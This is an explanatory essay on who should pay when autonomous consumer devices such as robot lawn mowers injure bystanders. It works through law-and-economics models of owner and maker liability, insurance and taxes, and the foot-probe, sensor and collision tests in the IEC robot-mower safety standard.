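# Making the makers of autonomous consumer devices answer for harm to bystanders

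## Why buyers do not protect bystanders

Under product liability law, makers and sellers pay for injuries their goods cause. Much of the argument about it concerns customers, who chose the product and paid for it. A bystander is a person harmed by a product that he or she neither bought nor was using. Autonomous consumer devices, such as robot lawn mowers, work in and around homes with nobody steering them and bring bystanders close to machines that somebody else chose, installed and switched on.

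Suppose a robot mower, running on a timer while its owner is indoors, crosses an unfenced boundary and cuts the foot of a four-year-old playing next door. The company that designed the mower is the maker, the shop is the seller, the man who bought it and set its timer is the owner, and the child is the bystander. Robot mowers do injure small children. The Local's *Today in Austria* (2024) reported that one badly injured the foot of an 11-month-old boy as he crawled in a garden in Carinthia. Surgeons in Klagenfurt operated for two hours, with further procedures to come, and the hospital said two to three young children need treatment each year, some after amputations.

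The maker in the example could have shielded the blade better, fitted a camera, or made the motor cut out at the edge of the lawn. Robomow's *User Guide* (2021) covers a family of mowers that stay inside a wire laid around the lawn. It describes an obstruction sensor that responds when the mower collides with something. The blade may then take up to two seconds to stop, during which it could still injure a foot under the cutting deck.

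The owner could have put up a fence. Robomow requires owners to warn the neighbours and, if the lawn is open to a neighbour's property, either to stay with the mower while it runs or to fence the lawn. It also says they should add a rigid edge at least 15 cm high near a children's play area, to help keep the mower in. In a separate safety manual, Robomow tells the owner, "You are responsible for accidents".

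A shop assistant could have asked whether the garden had a fence and recommended a different model if it did not. The child could have done nothing to prevent the accident. Her parents could have kept her indoors, but it would be odd to require that of people on their own lawn. The warning that Robomow wants neighbours to receive would not have helped them much, because it concerns people who walk onto the owner's grass, and in this accident the mower came to the child.

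### A cost outside the sale

Economists call the child's injury an external cost because it falls on someone outside the sale and is not included in the price. External costs lead to too little safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a mower costs €1,000 to make and sell, that one in 10,000 injures a neighbour during its life, and that each injury costs the family €500,000. The expected harm to neighbours is then €50 per mower. A boundary sensor that adds €20 to the cost and prevents four of every five injuries would save €40 of harm, so it is worth fitting. But the buyer pays the €20 and the neighbours get the benefit, so a maker who fits the sensor has a more expensive mower to sell and little to offer the buyer in return. A neighbour could in principle offer the buyer €20 to choose the safer model, but she is not there when he chooses and may not know he is buying a mower.

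If the maker has to pay for the injuries, each mower without the sensor costs it an extra €50 in expected payments. With the sensor, the extra cost is €30, made up of €20 for the part and €10 for the injuries that still happen, so the maker fits the sensor. The maker has then internalized the cost of the injuries, meaning that it bears a cost it causes and so has a reason to reduce it.

The example leaves out that many buyers have children of their own, which gives them some reason to care. Koskimäki and Sinikumpu (2026), in *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment*, reviewed ten children under 13 who needed surgery at Oulu university hospital in Finland between 2009 and 2023 after accidents with lawnmowers of all kinds. Nine of the accidents happened in home yards, where a buyer's own family is likely to be. A parent who pays for a well-guarded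 blade also protects the toddler next door. Demand is likely to be weakest for features that mostly benefit people outside the buyer's yard, such as a mower's ability to stop reliably at the boundary.

Standards, regulators and courts can protect bystanders when buyers do not. A standard sets out the design features a machine should have and the tests it should pass before anyone sells it. A regulator can order an unsafe model off the market or penalize its maker. A court can make the maker, seller or owner pay the injured person afterwards. How much courts add to standards and regulation is disputed, even when the injured person is a customer.

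### Customers and strangers

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell, both professors of law and economics, asked whether the benefits of product liability exceed its costs. They used "product liability" to mean only manufacturers' liability to their own customers, and they counted as benefits only what it adds to the work of other institutions.

"The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" argues that liability often does little to improve safety. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous stop buying it or pay less for it, so firms have a commercial reason to make products safe even if nobody can sue. Regulators also set safety rules for drugs, food, cars and household appliances. Both pressures are strongest on widely sold products, because journalists, consumers and officials notice when something goes wrong. The paper cites studies of general aviation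 aircraft, motor vehicles and childhood vaccines that failed to find that liability measurably improved safety.

Polinsky and Shavell considered two further benefits of liability. It raises prices, which can signal danger to buyers, but this helps only to the extent that buyers misjudge the danger. It also compensates the injured, though private and public insurance often provides much of that compensation already. They weighed these benefits against legal expenses, which average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. They concluded that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong, as they are for many widely sold products.

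Polinsky and Shavell's argument may apply to an owner who cuts his own hand on a robot mower, but it changes near the end of their article, where they turn to "strangers", people whom a firm injures although they are not its customers. When the victims are strangers, they wrote, market forces will not induce firms to increase safety. A pizza parlour that gives its customers food poisoning loses business, but people go on buying its pizza if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion between the first and second quarters of 1989, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though one quarter's revenue is weak evidence because it also moves with the price of oil.

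Including the cost of harm in the price also matters more when strangers are at risk. A customer who knows that the food might poison him needs no surcharge to put him off, but one who knows that the delivery van endangers pedestrians may well order anyway. In the mower figures above, liability would raise the price from €1,000 to €1,030. Someone who values a robot mower at €1,010 would then stay with an ordinary one. That is the right outcome, because the robot would cost him and his neighbours together more than it is worth to him.

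Most of the strangers in the article are victims of accidents in a firm's own operations, such as an oil spill, a collapsing crane or an explosion at a chemical factory. The mower is a harder case because it does the harm after a customer has taken it home. Polinsky and Shavell extend the point about prices to product accidents that injure strangers. But when a mower maims a neighbour's child, parents who read the news also learn something about the danger to their own children, and sales might well suffer. An owner who expects the neighbours to sue him also has a reason to want a safer machine, which is why the choice between charging the owner and charging the maker needs a separate model. So the market penalty for hurting a bystander is probably above zero for mowers. It is still smaller than the penalty for hurting a customer, and it depends on what the injury happens to reveal about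 risks to buyers.

Two law professors, Goldberg and Zipursky, responded sharply to the article in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They called its evidence scant: anecdotes about falling sales, inconclusive studies and a little economic theory. They thought it placed far too much confidence in markets and in regulators, whose failings frustrate critics across the political spectrum. They also objected that, in their reading, its argument for doing without product liability would eliminate ordinary negligence claims, which in American courts require proof that the maker failed to take reasonable care, as well as strict liability claims, which do not. They warned that "strict" is a misleading label for products, since the maker of a harmless-looking device that hurts someone does not pay automatically. The product must be defective, and the court looks first at the product's condition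 and only then, if at all, at the maker's conduct. Above all, they objected that the article did not mention accountability, the principle that someone wrongfully injured by the sale of a dangerous product should be able to make the manufacturer answer for it.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell replied that Goldberg and Zipursky had attacked a straw man. They said that whether liability is worth having depends on the product, and that they had never proposed ending it for all widely sold products. Goldberg and Zipursky, they said, had not denied that the benefits of liability are incremental, had cited no study in which it reduced accident rates, and had left out its costs. They compared using the courts to compensate people to using a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn. They discussed accountability only briefly, noting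 among other things that an insured firm does not directly pay for the harm it causes.

Goldberg and Zipursky were right to object that three kinds of product are a thin basis for doubting liability across a whole economy. Polinsky and Shavell replied, also correctly, that a case for liability has to count its costs. But this dispute was about injuries to customers, so it matters less for the neighbour's child. Polinsky and Shavell already accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger, and the principle of accountability, as Goldberg and Zipursky word it, does not depend on who bought the product. Expense remains an objection. Polinsky and Shavell note that lawsuits by strangers cost as much to run as lawsuits by customers, that insurance weakens the argument from compensation here too, and that regulation can also protect strangers.

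Robot mowers are regulated, but people disagree about whether the rules are strict enough. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) describes a German consumer test in which seven of eight models met the European safety standard concerning children's feet. The testers applied stricter criteria and marked down all eight.

### What autonomy changes

Mowers injured bystanders long before they drove themselves. None of the ten children in the study by Koskimäki and Sinikumpu was operating the machine, and ride-on mowers caused eight of the ten accidents. A ride-on mower has a driver who can look round and stop, although that did not prevent those eight accidents. A robot mower has no driver who might see the child. STIHL, another maker, tells its customers that such a mower is a high-speed cutting tool meant to run without an operator's active control or supervision.

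Makers know this and try to restore supervision through instructions. Robomow forbids owners to leave the mower unattended if they know that children are, or may be, in the vicinity. Later, the same guide invites them "to enjoy your free time, while your new friend looks after your lawn". An owner with an open lawn who followed the safety instructions would have to stand and watch a machine he bought to save time. Some owners will do this, but a maker that expects most of them to is relying on behaviour that its own sales pitch discourages.

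The owner also controls less than he used to. Someone pushing a mower decides where each pass goes, whereas the Robomow machine moves at random inside its wire. The owner still lays that wire and can walk along it to check it. Newer machines use satellite navigation, cameras and lasers instead of a wire, according to Digitec's *Robot mower tested* (2025), a retailer's summary of a magazine test of eight models. One of the eight failed on safety. A boundary set in software is much harder for an owner to inspect. Makers have also taken over the job of recognizing what is on the lawn. According to Husqvarna's *News & Media* page, the company launched mowers in 2026 with a camera and software that identifies an object and responds according to its type. The owner can neither see nor change the engineering that determines whether such a machine avoids a small bare foot.

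None of this proves that robotic mowers injure more bystanders than ordinary mowers do. A robot with a light pivoting blade and a good camera could well be safer than a ride-on mower driven by someone tired. But the owner of a robot can take fewer of the precautions. They can still fence the lawn and set the timer, while much of the rest is now up to the maker.

Unlike a petrol mower, an autonomous mower can change after it is sold if its maker can send it software updates. An update can improve the mower's detection of children years after the sale, or it can introduce a fault, so the mower that crosses the boundary may no longer behave like the one the buyer read about. The market pressure that Polinsky and Shavell describe depends on what customers learn about a product, and even a careful customer cannot read reviews of later updates before buying. The maker has already been paid for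 the mower when it decides whether to spend money on an update, and few owners will ask for one that chiefly protects neighbours.

### Bystanders that cannot sue

The child in the example can bring a claim through her parents. Animals such as hedgehogs are also third parties to the sale, but they have no legal claim of their own, so awarding damages to victims will never make the price of a mower reflect the hedgehogs it kills.

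The study *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 robot mowers and found that an encounter could injure or kill a hedgehog, depending on the model. It did not measure how often such encounters happen. Hedgehogs are vulnerable because they feed at night, when many owners run their quiet machines, and because they roll up when threatened instead of running away.

Public rules have to provide the protection that lawsuits cannot. Several German towns and districts have banned robot mowers from running at night. *Nachtfahrverbote für Mähroboter* (2025), a German advisory note on these bans, traces them to the law on protected species, whereas the usual night-time restrictions limit noise. The German Greens want a national ban and mandatory software updates, according to the OECD's *Robotic Lawn Mowers Cause Harm to Hedgehogs* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.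 A petition for a national night ban had more than 160,000 signatures by February 2026, according to a document from that year of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The document also reports that recent models, especially those combining cameras with laser sensors, are much better at steering around hedgehogs. Some buyers would gladly pay for that, but Germany has no standard test they could use to choose a model.

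## Deciding whether the owner or the maker should pay

A court that awards damages to the neighbour's child has to decide who should pay them. The owner chose the mower and ran it beside an open boundary, and the maker designed the machine that crossed it. Economists judge a way of dividing the damages by how it affects, before any accident happens, the safety of the maker's design, the owner's care in using the mower, and the number of people who buy one. The best division depends heavily on whether the owner could pay the full damages alone.

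### Owners who cannot pay

A serious injury to a child can cost more than a household owns. A person is judgment-proof if he is too poor or too little insured to pay for the harm he causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. He therefore takes too little care and takes up risky activities he would avoid if he had to pay their full cost.

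An owner with $30,000 in assets has little reason to buy $100,000 of liability insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 that he could never have paid himself. People who dislike risk get some benefit from being insured, but Shavell showed that even they will not buy insurance if their wealth is below a certain level.

Suppose a mower costs €1,000 to make and a sensor for detecting children adds €40. Over the mower's life, the sensor cuts the probability of injuring a neighbour's child from 0.0003 to 0.0001, and an injury does €400,000 of damage. Expected harm is €120 without the sensor and €40 with it. The sensor is worth fitting because it prevents €80 of expected harm and costs only €40.

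If only the owner is liable and he has €100,000, he expects to pay €30 without the sensor and €10 with it. The sensor would save him €20 but costs €40, so he buys the cheaper mower. An owner with €400,000 would save the full €80 and buy the sensor. Owners with less than €200,000 would not buy it, so makers have no reason to fit it for them.

### Who should pay first

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when a maker should pay for injuries that its customers cause. One of their examples is a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. In their model, makers compete until the price of a product just covers its cost. The maker spends x on the safety of each unit, and the owner puts y into care, in money or effort. The probability of an injury is π(x, y), which falls as x or y rises. An injury does damage d, and the owner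 has assets w.

Hay and Spier compared ways of dividing the damage under strict liability. Under consumer-only liability, the owner pays the damage or everything he has, whichever is smaller. Under residual-manufacturer liability, the owner pays the same amount and the maker pays the rest. In the mower example, the owner would pay €100,000 and the maker €300,000.

Leaving aside the ordinary costs of production, each mower costs society x + y + π(x, y)d, which is the maker's spending on safety, the owner's care and the expected harm. The buyer pays the price, takes care and expects to pay his own share of any damage. Because competition holds the price down to the maker's costs, the price is x plus the maker's expected share of the damage. The total cost to the buyer is therefore

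x + y + π(x, y) × (owner's share + maker's share).

If the owner's and maker's shares add up to the full damage, the buyer faces the mower's whole cost to society. He buys one only if it is worth that much to him, and makers attract him by offering the level of safety that minimizes that cost. After the purchase, only his own share affects how careful he is. So the shares should add up to the full damage, and the owner should bear as much of it as he can.

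Hay and Spier proved that when the owner can pay in full, holding only the owner liable produces the best possible result, with the right design, care and number of sales. Making the maker pay part of the damage would only weaken the owner's reason to be careful.

If owners cannot pay in full, consumer-only liability leads to careless use, unsafe designs and too many sales. Residual-manufacturer liability brings the shares back up to the full damage. Hay and Spier proved that it is the best strict rule when all owners have the same assets and pose the same risk, even if some value the product more than others. The invented mower shows how it changes the price:

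| | Without sensor | With sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the mower | €1,000 | €1,040 |
| Maker's expected payment | €90 | €30 |
| Price | €1,090 | €1,070 |
| Owner's expected payment | €30 | €10 |
| Total cost to the owner | €1,120 | €1,080 |

The sensor saves the owner €20 and the maker €60. The safer mower is now also cheaper, so the owner buys it even if they don't care about the neighbours.

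If the maker paid the entire €400,000, it would still install the sensor, but the owner would have less reason to be careful. Suppose that checking the edge of the lawn is €3 worth of trouble and cuts the remaining risk from 0.0001 to 0.00005, preventing €20 of expected harm. An owner who stands to lose €100,000 would check, because doing so cuts their expected loss by €5, but an owner who stands to lose nothing would not. If the check were €10 worth of trouble, it would still be worth doing, but neither owner would do it. Residual-manufacturer liability cannot fix this, because the owner has only €100,000 to lose.

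Shavell showed in 1986 that negligence gives a poor owner a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because an owner who takes proper care is not liable. If a court would treat buying a mower without the sensor as careless, the sensor would remove the owner's whole expected payment instead of two-thirds of it. Owners with about €133,000 or more would then buy the sensor, compared with €200,000 or more under strict liability, but the owner with €100,000 still would not.

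### When owners differ

Residual-manufacturer liability can do damage if some buyers are far more dangerous than others and makers cannot tell them apart. Hay and Spier gave the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of its potential buyers harm nobody and value the product at $12.99. The remaining 1% cause $300 of harm each and value the product at $310.01. No buyer can pay for any harm, and nobody can prevent it. Every sale is worthwhile, though a sale to a dangerous buyer creates a net gain of only one cent.

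Under consumer-only liability, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If makers have to pay for the harm, they expect to pay $3 per unit, so they charge $13. The harmless buyers won't pay that, so they leave. The makers then have only dangerous customers and must charge $310, which those customers are just willing to pay. Out of every 100 people, 99 harmless buyers each lose the $2.99 they would have gained, while the one dangerous customer still does $300 of harm.

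This happens because the maker's liability adds the *average* buyer's harm to the price. Ideally the price would reflect the harm done by the buyers whose decision depends on it, who in the example are harmless. If the dangerous buyers are more sensitive to price, residual-manufacturer liability raises the price too little but still works better than consumer-only liability. Hay and Spier considered scaling the maker's damages up or down to correct the price, but a court would need to know a great deal about the market, and the change would also distort the maker's spending on safety.

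The example shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does. It assumes that no design can prevent the harm, which leaves out the main benefit of maker liability, and it depends on a margin of one cent. In the mower example, the sensor and the maker's liability together add €70 to the price of a €1,000 machine. Some people with securely fenced gardens would decide against a robot at that price, but most probably wouldn't. There is also no obvious reason why people with open lawns would be much keener on robot mowers than people with fences.

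Differences in buyers' wealth cause another distortion. Hay and Spier (2003), in the working-paper version of *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, illustrated it with a product that costs nothing to make and has a one-in-three chance of doing $12 of harm. Expected harm is $4, so anyone who values the product at more than $4 should have it. Half of the buyers can pay for the harm and half have nothing. If makers are liable for what the penniless half cannot pay, they expect to pay $2 per sale on average and charge $2. A solvent buyer then pays $2 in the price for other people's accidents and expects to pay $4 in damages for his own, so he buys only if he values the product at $6 or more.

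Makers can win back solvent owners with a separate product. In the mower example, an owner with no assets would pay €1,080 for a mower with the sensor, including €40 for the maker's expected liability. A maker could sell the same mower to a solvent owner for €1,040, because that owner would pay for any injury himself. But penniless owners would also buy it at that price, since the maker cannot see how much money they have. To deter them, the maker adds another €40 of safety equipment to the solvent owner's model. Penniless owners have no use for the equipment, while solvent owners want some of it because it lowers their expected damages, even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

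Hay and Spier concluded that residual-manufacturer liability, under which the maker pays whatever damages the owner can't, is better if enough owners are insolvent, and that consumer-only liability is better if few are. Residual liability makes solvent owners overpay for safety, but this is a mild objection when the concern is harm to bystanders, because the added safety protects people like the children next door.

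The case for residual-manufacturer liability, under which the maker pays whatever harm the owner cannot, also depends on competition. *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers* (Friehe, Rössler and Schulte, 2023) replaces the competing makers with a monopolist and finds that this liability works better whenever buyers differ only in wealth. The case for it is harder to make if buyers differ in how much harm they do and the monopolist cannot tell who is dangerous. A monopolist already limits sales to keep its price up, and liability for customers who cannot pay gives it another reason to serve fewer people. The robot mower market has several brands and is neither perfectly competitive nor a monopoly. The worry about driving out harmless buyers therefore deserves more weight than the worry about differences in wealth.

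### How well the model fits a robot mower

Hay and Spier argue that the owner should pay first because buyers can observe how safe a product is when they buy it, and makers cannot observe or control how carefully people use it. Neither assumption fits a robot mower very well.

A buyer cannot easily judge software that recognizes children, especially if later updates will change it. Suppose a wealthy owner wrongly believes that the €40 sensor cuts the risk only from 0.0003 to 0.00025. He expects it to save him only €20 in damages, so he does not buy it. Residual-manufacturer liability does not correct his mistake, because the maker owes nothing when the owner can pay in full. If buyers commonly underrate safety features, the maker should pay part of the damages even when the owner is rich.

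Friehe, Rößler and Dong (2020), in *Liability for Third-Party Harm When Harm-Inflicting Consumers Are Present Biased*, reached a similar conclusion about buyers who give too much weight to the present. They found a reason to shift some losses to the maker even where strict liability for the consumer would otherwise work perfectly. A shopper comparing €40 today with a remote chance of ruin in five years may well be such a buyer.

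Makers, however, can now see and control more than they used to. Hay and Spier contrasted them with employers, who answer for their employees' accidents but can also supervise and dismiss them. The maker of a petrol mower has no such power after the sale, but the maker of a connected robot could stop it from starting until the owner has checked its boundary, or record how often it leaves the lawn. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that making one party answer for another tends to improve care if the first can observe what the second does, because the first will then insist on it. That is an argument for giving makers of connected devices a larger share of the liability.

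Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, modelled robots whose human operators keep some control. They assumed that spending on better robots makes human care less effective, since the machine takes over decisions from the person. They noted that the operator's incentives would no longer matter if a robot were fully automated. They proposed that careless operators should pay for accidents and that the maker should pay if neither the operator nor the victim was careless.

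Guerra and colleagues call their rule "manufacturer residual liability", which is easily confused with Hay and Spier's term. Hay and Spier's maker pays what the owner cannot afford. In the proposal by Guerra and colleagues, the maker pays when nobody else was at fault. For a €400,000 injury and an owner with €100,000, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | If the owner was careful | If the owner was careless |
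|---|---|---|
| Consumer-only liability | Owner pays €100,000; €300,000 goes unpaid | Owner pays €100,000; €300,000 goes unpaid |
| Residual-manufacturer liability | Owner pays €100,000; maker pays €300,000 | Owner pays €100,000; maker pays €300,000 |
| Maker pays if nobody else was careless | Maker pays €400,000 | Owner pays €100,000; €300,000 goes unpaid |

Under residual-manufacturer liability, an owner who fenced his lawn and followed every instruction would lose his savings even if the cause was a software fault he could not have found. That is harsh, and it does little for safety if he could have done nothing more to prevent the harm. Under the rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, he would not have to pay, but a child whose neighbour was careless and poor would receive a quarter of her damages.

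For robot mowers, a combination looks better than either rule alone. If the owner had been careful, the maker would pay for all the damage. A careless owner would pay as much as they could afford, and the maker would pay the rest. Together they would always cover the full damage, so the maker would have the right incentive to fit the sensor, and the owner would have the stronger incentive to take care that negligence provides. The drawback is that many cases would involve a dispute about the owner's conduct, which strict liability avoids.

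Hay and Spier also assumed that victims receive compensation automatically. In practice a family has to find out what happened, decide to claim and pay a lawyer. If only half of the injured families claimed, liability would make the sensor worth €40 to the owner and maker together, exactly what it costs. If fewer claimed, nobody would have a financial reason to fit it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, question whether victims' reluctance to sue affects precautions in the same way as injurers' lack of money. For mowers the effects probably differ in at least one way, because lack of money matters most after severe injuries, while families are less likely to claim after minor ones.

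Hay and Spier also left legal costs out of their calculations. They acknowledged that maker liability makes practical sense only if owners' unpaid damages are large enough to justify the extra litigation, and they worried that sympathetic juries might award far too much. Polinsky and Shavell noted that legal expenses exceed, on average, what victims receive. But €300,000 in unpaid damages for a maimed child can justify the cost of a lawsuit, unlike €3,000.

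Paying the damages to the state would keep the incentive without overpaying anyone. According to Guerra and colleagues, Shavell has proposed doing this for automated vehicles, under strict liability. They object that victims would then go uncompensated and would have no reason to sue. That is a serious defect when the victim is, for example, a child who needs years of treatment.

The model also has only one maker, but a robot mower may combine one company's camera with another's software. In their 2003 version, Hay and Spier suggested that, other things being equal, whoever is better placed to reduce the harm should pay a larger share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the firms behind an AI system, any of which may spend too little on prevention if it is not itself liable.

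### Taxes and compulsory insurance

A government could tax mowers instead of holding their makers liable. Hay and Spier accepted that a well-chosen tax could produce the right number of sales, perhaps with lower legal costs. But officials would have to adjust it for each market, and a tax alone would give makers too little reason to design safer products. They thought that safety regulation, or liability for makers whose designs fall below an acceptable standard, might give them enough reason. They also pointed out that makers probably know more than regulators about which design changes are feasible, and that liability lets makers decide which changes to make.

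In the mower example, a flat tax of €90 would raise the price of every mower equally, so the owner with €100,000 would still refuse to pay €40 for a sensor that saves him €20. A tax of €90 on mowers without the sensor and €30 on mowers with it would persuade him to buy it. But officials could set those rates only if they knew how often each design injures someone. For the tax to replace compensation, they would also have to spend the revenue on injured children.

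Compulsory insurance for owners would at least compensate victims, but Hay and Spier had two objections to it. If insurers cannot tell safe owners from dangerous ones, everyone pays a premium based on average harm, which can drive away harmless buyers just as maker liability can. And if makers face no liability and no safety rules, they still have too little reason to improve their products.

The objection about product safety is weaker if insurers can set a different premium for each model. With €400,000 of cover, a fair premium would be €120 for a mower without the sensor and €40 for a mower with it. The sensor costs €40 and would save the owner €80 in premiums, so he would buy it. Shavell's 2005 article explains why insurance can strengthen incentives. A person with $100,000 and no insurance gains $100 by cutting the probability of a large accident by 0.1 percentage points. If he has $500,000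 of cover and the premium depends on his precautions, he gains $500.

An insurer can easily check which mower someone owns, but not whether he inspects the edge of his lawn. Shavell found that compulsory insurance generally makes people less careful when insurers cannot observe their precautions. The fully insured owner would stop making the €3 check, because it would affect neither his premium nor his savings. This loss of care matters less for a robot than for a machine with a driver, because the owner has less to do. Insurers would also need accident figures for each model and perhaps for each software update, and serious injuries may be too rare to provide them quickly.

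Shavell also considered allowing only people with enough assets to take part in a risky activity. For mowers, this rule would stop someone with €50,000 from owning one, even though he could easily pay for the €40 of harm it is expected to do. Requiring insurance makes more sense for a household product.

But compulsory insurance for owners would undercut residual-manufacturer liability. Once every owner had €400,000 of cover, makers would have nothing left to pay unless the law let insurers recover money from them. The effect on design would then depend entirely on how well insurers priced the risk of each model.

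Requiring makers to insure would avoid this. It would also help when makers cannot pay, a possibility that Hay and Spier's model excludes. A small importer of cheap mowers might be no more able to find €300,000 than its customers are. Shavell argued that full compulsory cover is desirable for firms that injure people other than their customers, provided insurers can observe how careful the firms are. An insurer could examine one mower model instead of thousands of lawns. A firm can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium, so the requirement need not shut down a worthwhile business. The premium would become part of the mower's price, which fits Hay and Spier's remark that maker liability amounts to selling the product with an insurance policy.

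## Writing bystander protection into an appliance standard

A maker that expects to pay for injuries still has to decide how much shielding is enough, and a court can judge that decision only after somebody is hurt. A safety standard sets the requirement before the device is sold. Its drafters turn a harm, such as a child's foot reaching the blade, into a test that any laboratory can repeat.

The standard for robot mowers is IEC 60335-2-107, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2012 and issued in a second edition in 2017. According to IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), the second edition covers all the significant hazards of these mowers, both in intended use and in misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. Its scope does not limit protection to the buyer.

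### Adapting a general standard

IEC 60335-1, or Part 1, contains the general safety rules for household electrical appliances. Part 2-107 adapts them to robot mowers clause by clause. Its 2020 text, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), combines the second edition with its first amendment and labels each change to Part 1 an "addition", a "modification" or a "replacement". The general clause on stability and mechanical hazards, for example, gains tests in which a technician pushes model feet at a mower. Rules in Part 1 that the mower text does not mention still apply as far as they are relevant.

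This method saves the drafters from writing new rules on wiring and fire, so they can concentrate on the blade. But a reader needs both documents to know what a mower must do, and the IEC charges 405 Swiss francs for the 2017 edition of the mower part alone.

IEC technical committee 116, which works on the safety of motor-operated electric tools, drafted the standard. Any interested national committee can take part, as can governments and non-governmental organizations that work with the IEC. *Household and similar electrical appliances*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives December 2005 as the project's start date, so the first edition took at least six years. The IEC offers its standards as recommendations and leaves certification to independent bodies.

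### Feet and fingers

The enclosure around the blade must keep feet from accidentally reaching it, "so far as reasonably practicable". IEC's 2020 amendment to *Household and similar electrical appliances* sets out three tests of this, all using test probes (standard models of body parts) with the blade in its most unfavourable position.

To test for an adult's foot, the laboratory stands the mower on a hard, flat surface with its guards in place and nothing moving. A technician pushes a model foot towards the blade from all around the machine, with the sole level at any height and then tilted by up to 15 degrees. The technician stops when the horizontal push reaches 20 newtons (roughly the weight of two kilograms), when the mower lifts or moves, or when the foot reaches the blade's path. The mower passes if the foot never enters that path. The standing-child test repeats the procedure with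 a model of a child's foot.

A pass means that a foot pushed gently at a stationary mower will not reach the blade. A child may run into the mower and push much harder, or kick its edge up and open a gap. The test does not measure that gap because the technician stops as soon as the machine lifts. In these cases, protection depends on the mower's sensors.

The kneeling-child test is closer to the accident next door, because the mower comes to the foot. The mower runs by itself, blade turning, on a surface large enough for it to reach full speed. A technician places a model foot in its path in up to ten positions, always with the toe pointing towards the mower, and holds it as still as possible. The foot's sole is about 3 mm thick and has a specified hardness and grip, presumably because a slippery foot would slide away from a mower that might climb over a real one. The foot stays in place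 for 20 seconds, or until the mower has moved right away or has stopped and needs a manual reset. The mower passes if the turning blade never touches the foot.

A mower can therefore hit the foot, or even ride up onto it, and still pass. A real child might pull the foot away, but might also kick it under the deck. The test also uses only a foot, whereas a crawling child, like the 11-month-old boy hurt in Carinthia, puts hands in front of a mower as well.

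Two separate probes represent fingers. One has its joints locked straight and a round stop face 50 mm across, and the other has joints that bend and a long handle. A technician can use them to check how far fingers get towards the blade before the enclosure stops them.

### When a mower climbs onto something

The enclosure protects a foot best while the mower is flat on the ground. If a child picks up one side, or the mower climbs onto a leg, the gap under the deck grows. A lift sensor responds when something raises the whole machine, and a tilt sensor responds when it leans too far.

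CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, publishes its own version of the mower standard, EN 50636-2-107. Under its 2021 amendment, which the Slovenian standards body SIST issued as *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the blade must stop within two seconds of either sensor responding. The mower may then try to free itself, but only in a different direction and with the blade stopped. The two-second limit helps most when a mower is slowly climbing over something, but a child who lifts the edge can get a hand underneath in much less time.

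The laboratory also checks how the blade stops when the electronics have a fault. The blade may then take twice as long as the normal limit, provided that somebody has to restart it by hand and the mower allows only one such restart. Alternatively, the blade may still be turning after the doubled time if its energy is no more than 0.1 joules. The technician then repeats the test, and the mower must either meet the normal limit or disable the blade until a qualified person repairs it. The energy of a spinning blade is

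E = ½Iω²,

where I is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to stop, and ω is its speed of rotation in radians per second. A 200-gram disc with a radius of 10 cm has a moment of inertia of 0.001 kg m². At 0.1 joules it would be turning at about 14 radians per second, or a little over twice a second.

A rollover sensor prevents the wheels and blade from starting when the mower is upside down. It protects anyone who finds an overturned mower, as well as a child who turns one over. To test the sensor, the technician turns the mower over and tries to start it.

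Every mower also needs a stop button on top that overrides all the other controls. The button must be at least 35 mm across and work with a push of no more than 30 newtons. Restarting takes two separate actions, a code of at least four characters or a series of key presses. If a neighbour sees the mower approaching her daughter and reaches it in time, she can use the button without knowing anything else about the machine.

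### When a mower bumps into someone

An obstruction sensor detects when the mower has hit something or is about to. IEC's 2021 amendment to *Household and similar electrical appliances* limits the force of a collision to 260 newtons in the first half-second and 130 newtons after that. To test this, a technician makes the mower hit a spring-loaded plate five times and averages the results, so one collision can exceed the limit if the others are gentler. For guidance on these forces, the amendment refers to a technical specification on collaborative robots, which work alongside people, but a force that an adult worker can tolerate might still hurt a toddler.

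After a collision, the wheels must stop driving the mower forward within a time

t = D/v,

where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point that the blade tips reach, and v is its speed on approach. If D is 15 cm and the mower is travelling at half a metre per second, it has 0.3 seconds. Even without slowing down, it would need that long to bring the blade to the place where it first touched the child.

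When its sensor is triggered, the mower must back off or turn so that the sensor clears within three seconds. The blade has to stop only if the sensor does not clear in that time. If the sensor still has not cleared ten seconds after the mower stopped, the wheels must shut down until somebody completes a restart procedure. A mower that bumps a toddler's leg can therefore turn away with its blade still spinning, so the enclosure has to protect the leg in the meantime.

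The European text of 2021 also limits the energy of a collision to 5 joules. A 10 kg mower reaches that limit at one metre per second and a 20 kg mower at about 0.7 metres per second, so heavier machines have to go more slowly. The IEC's 2021 wording contains the force limits but no energy limit. CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), a draft amendment meant to adopt the IEC's wording, would presumably drop the European energy limit. Dropping it need not make collisions worse, because force is a more direct measure of what a child feels. But an energy limit covers the whole machine, whereas the force test depends on how the mower hits one small plate.

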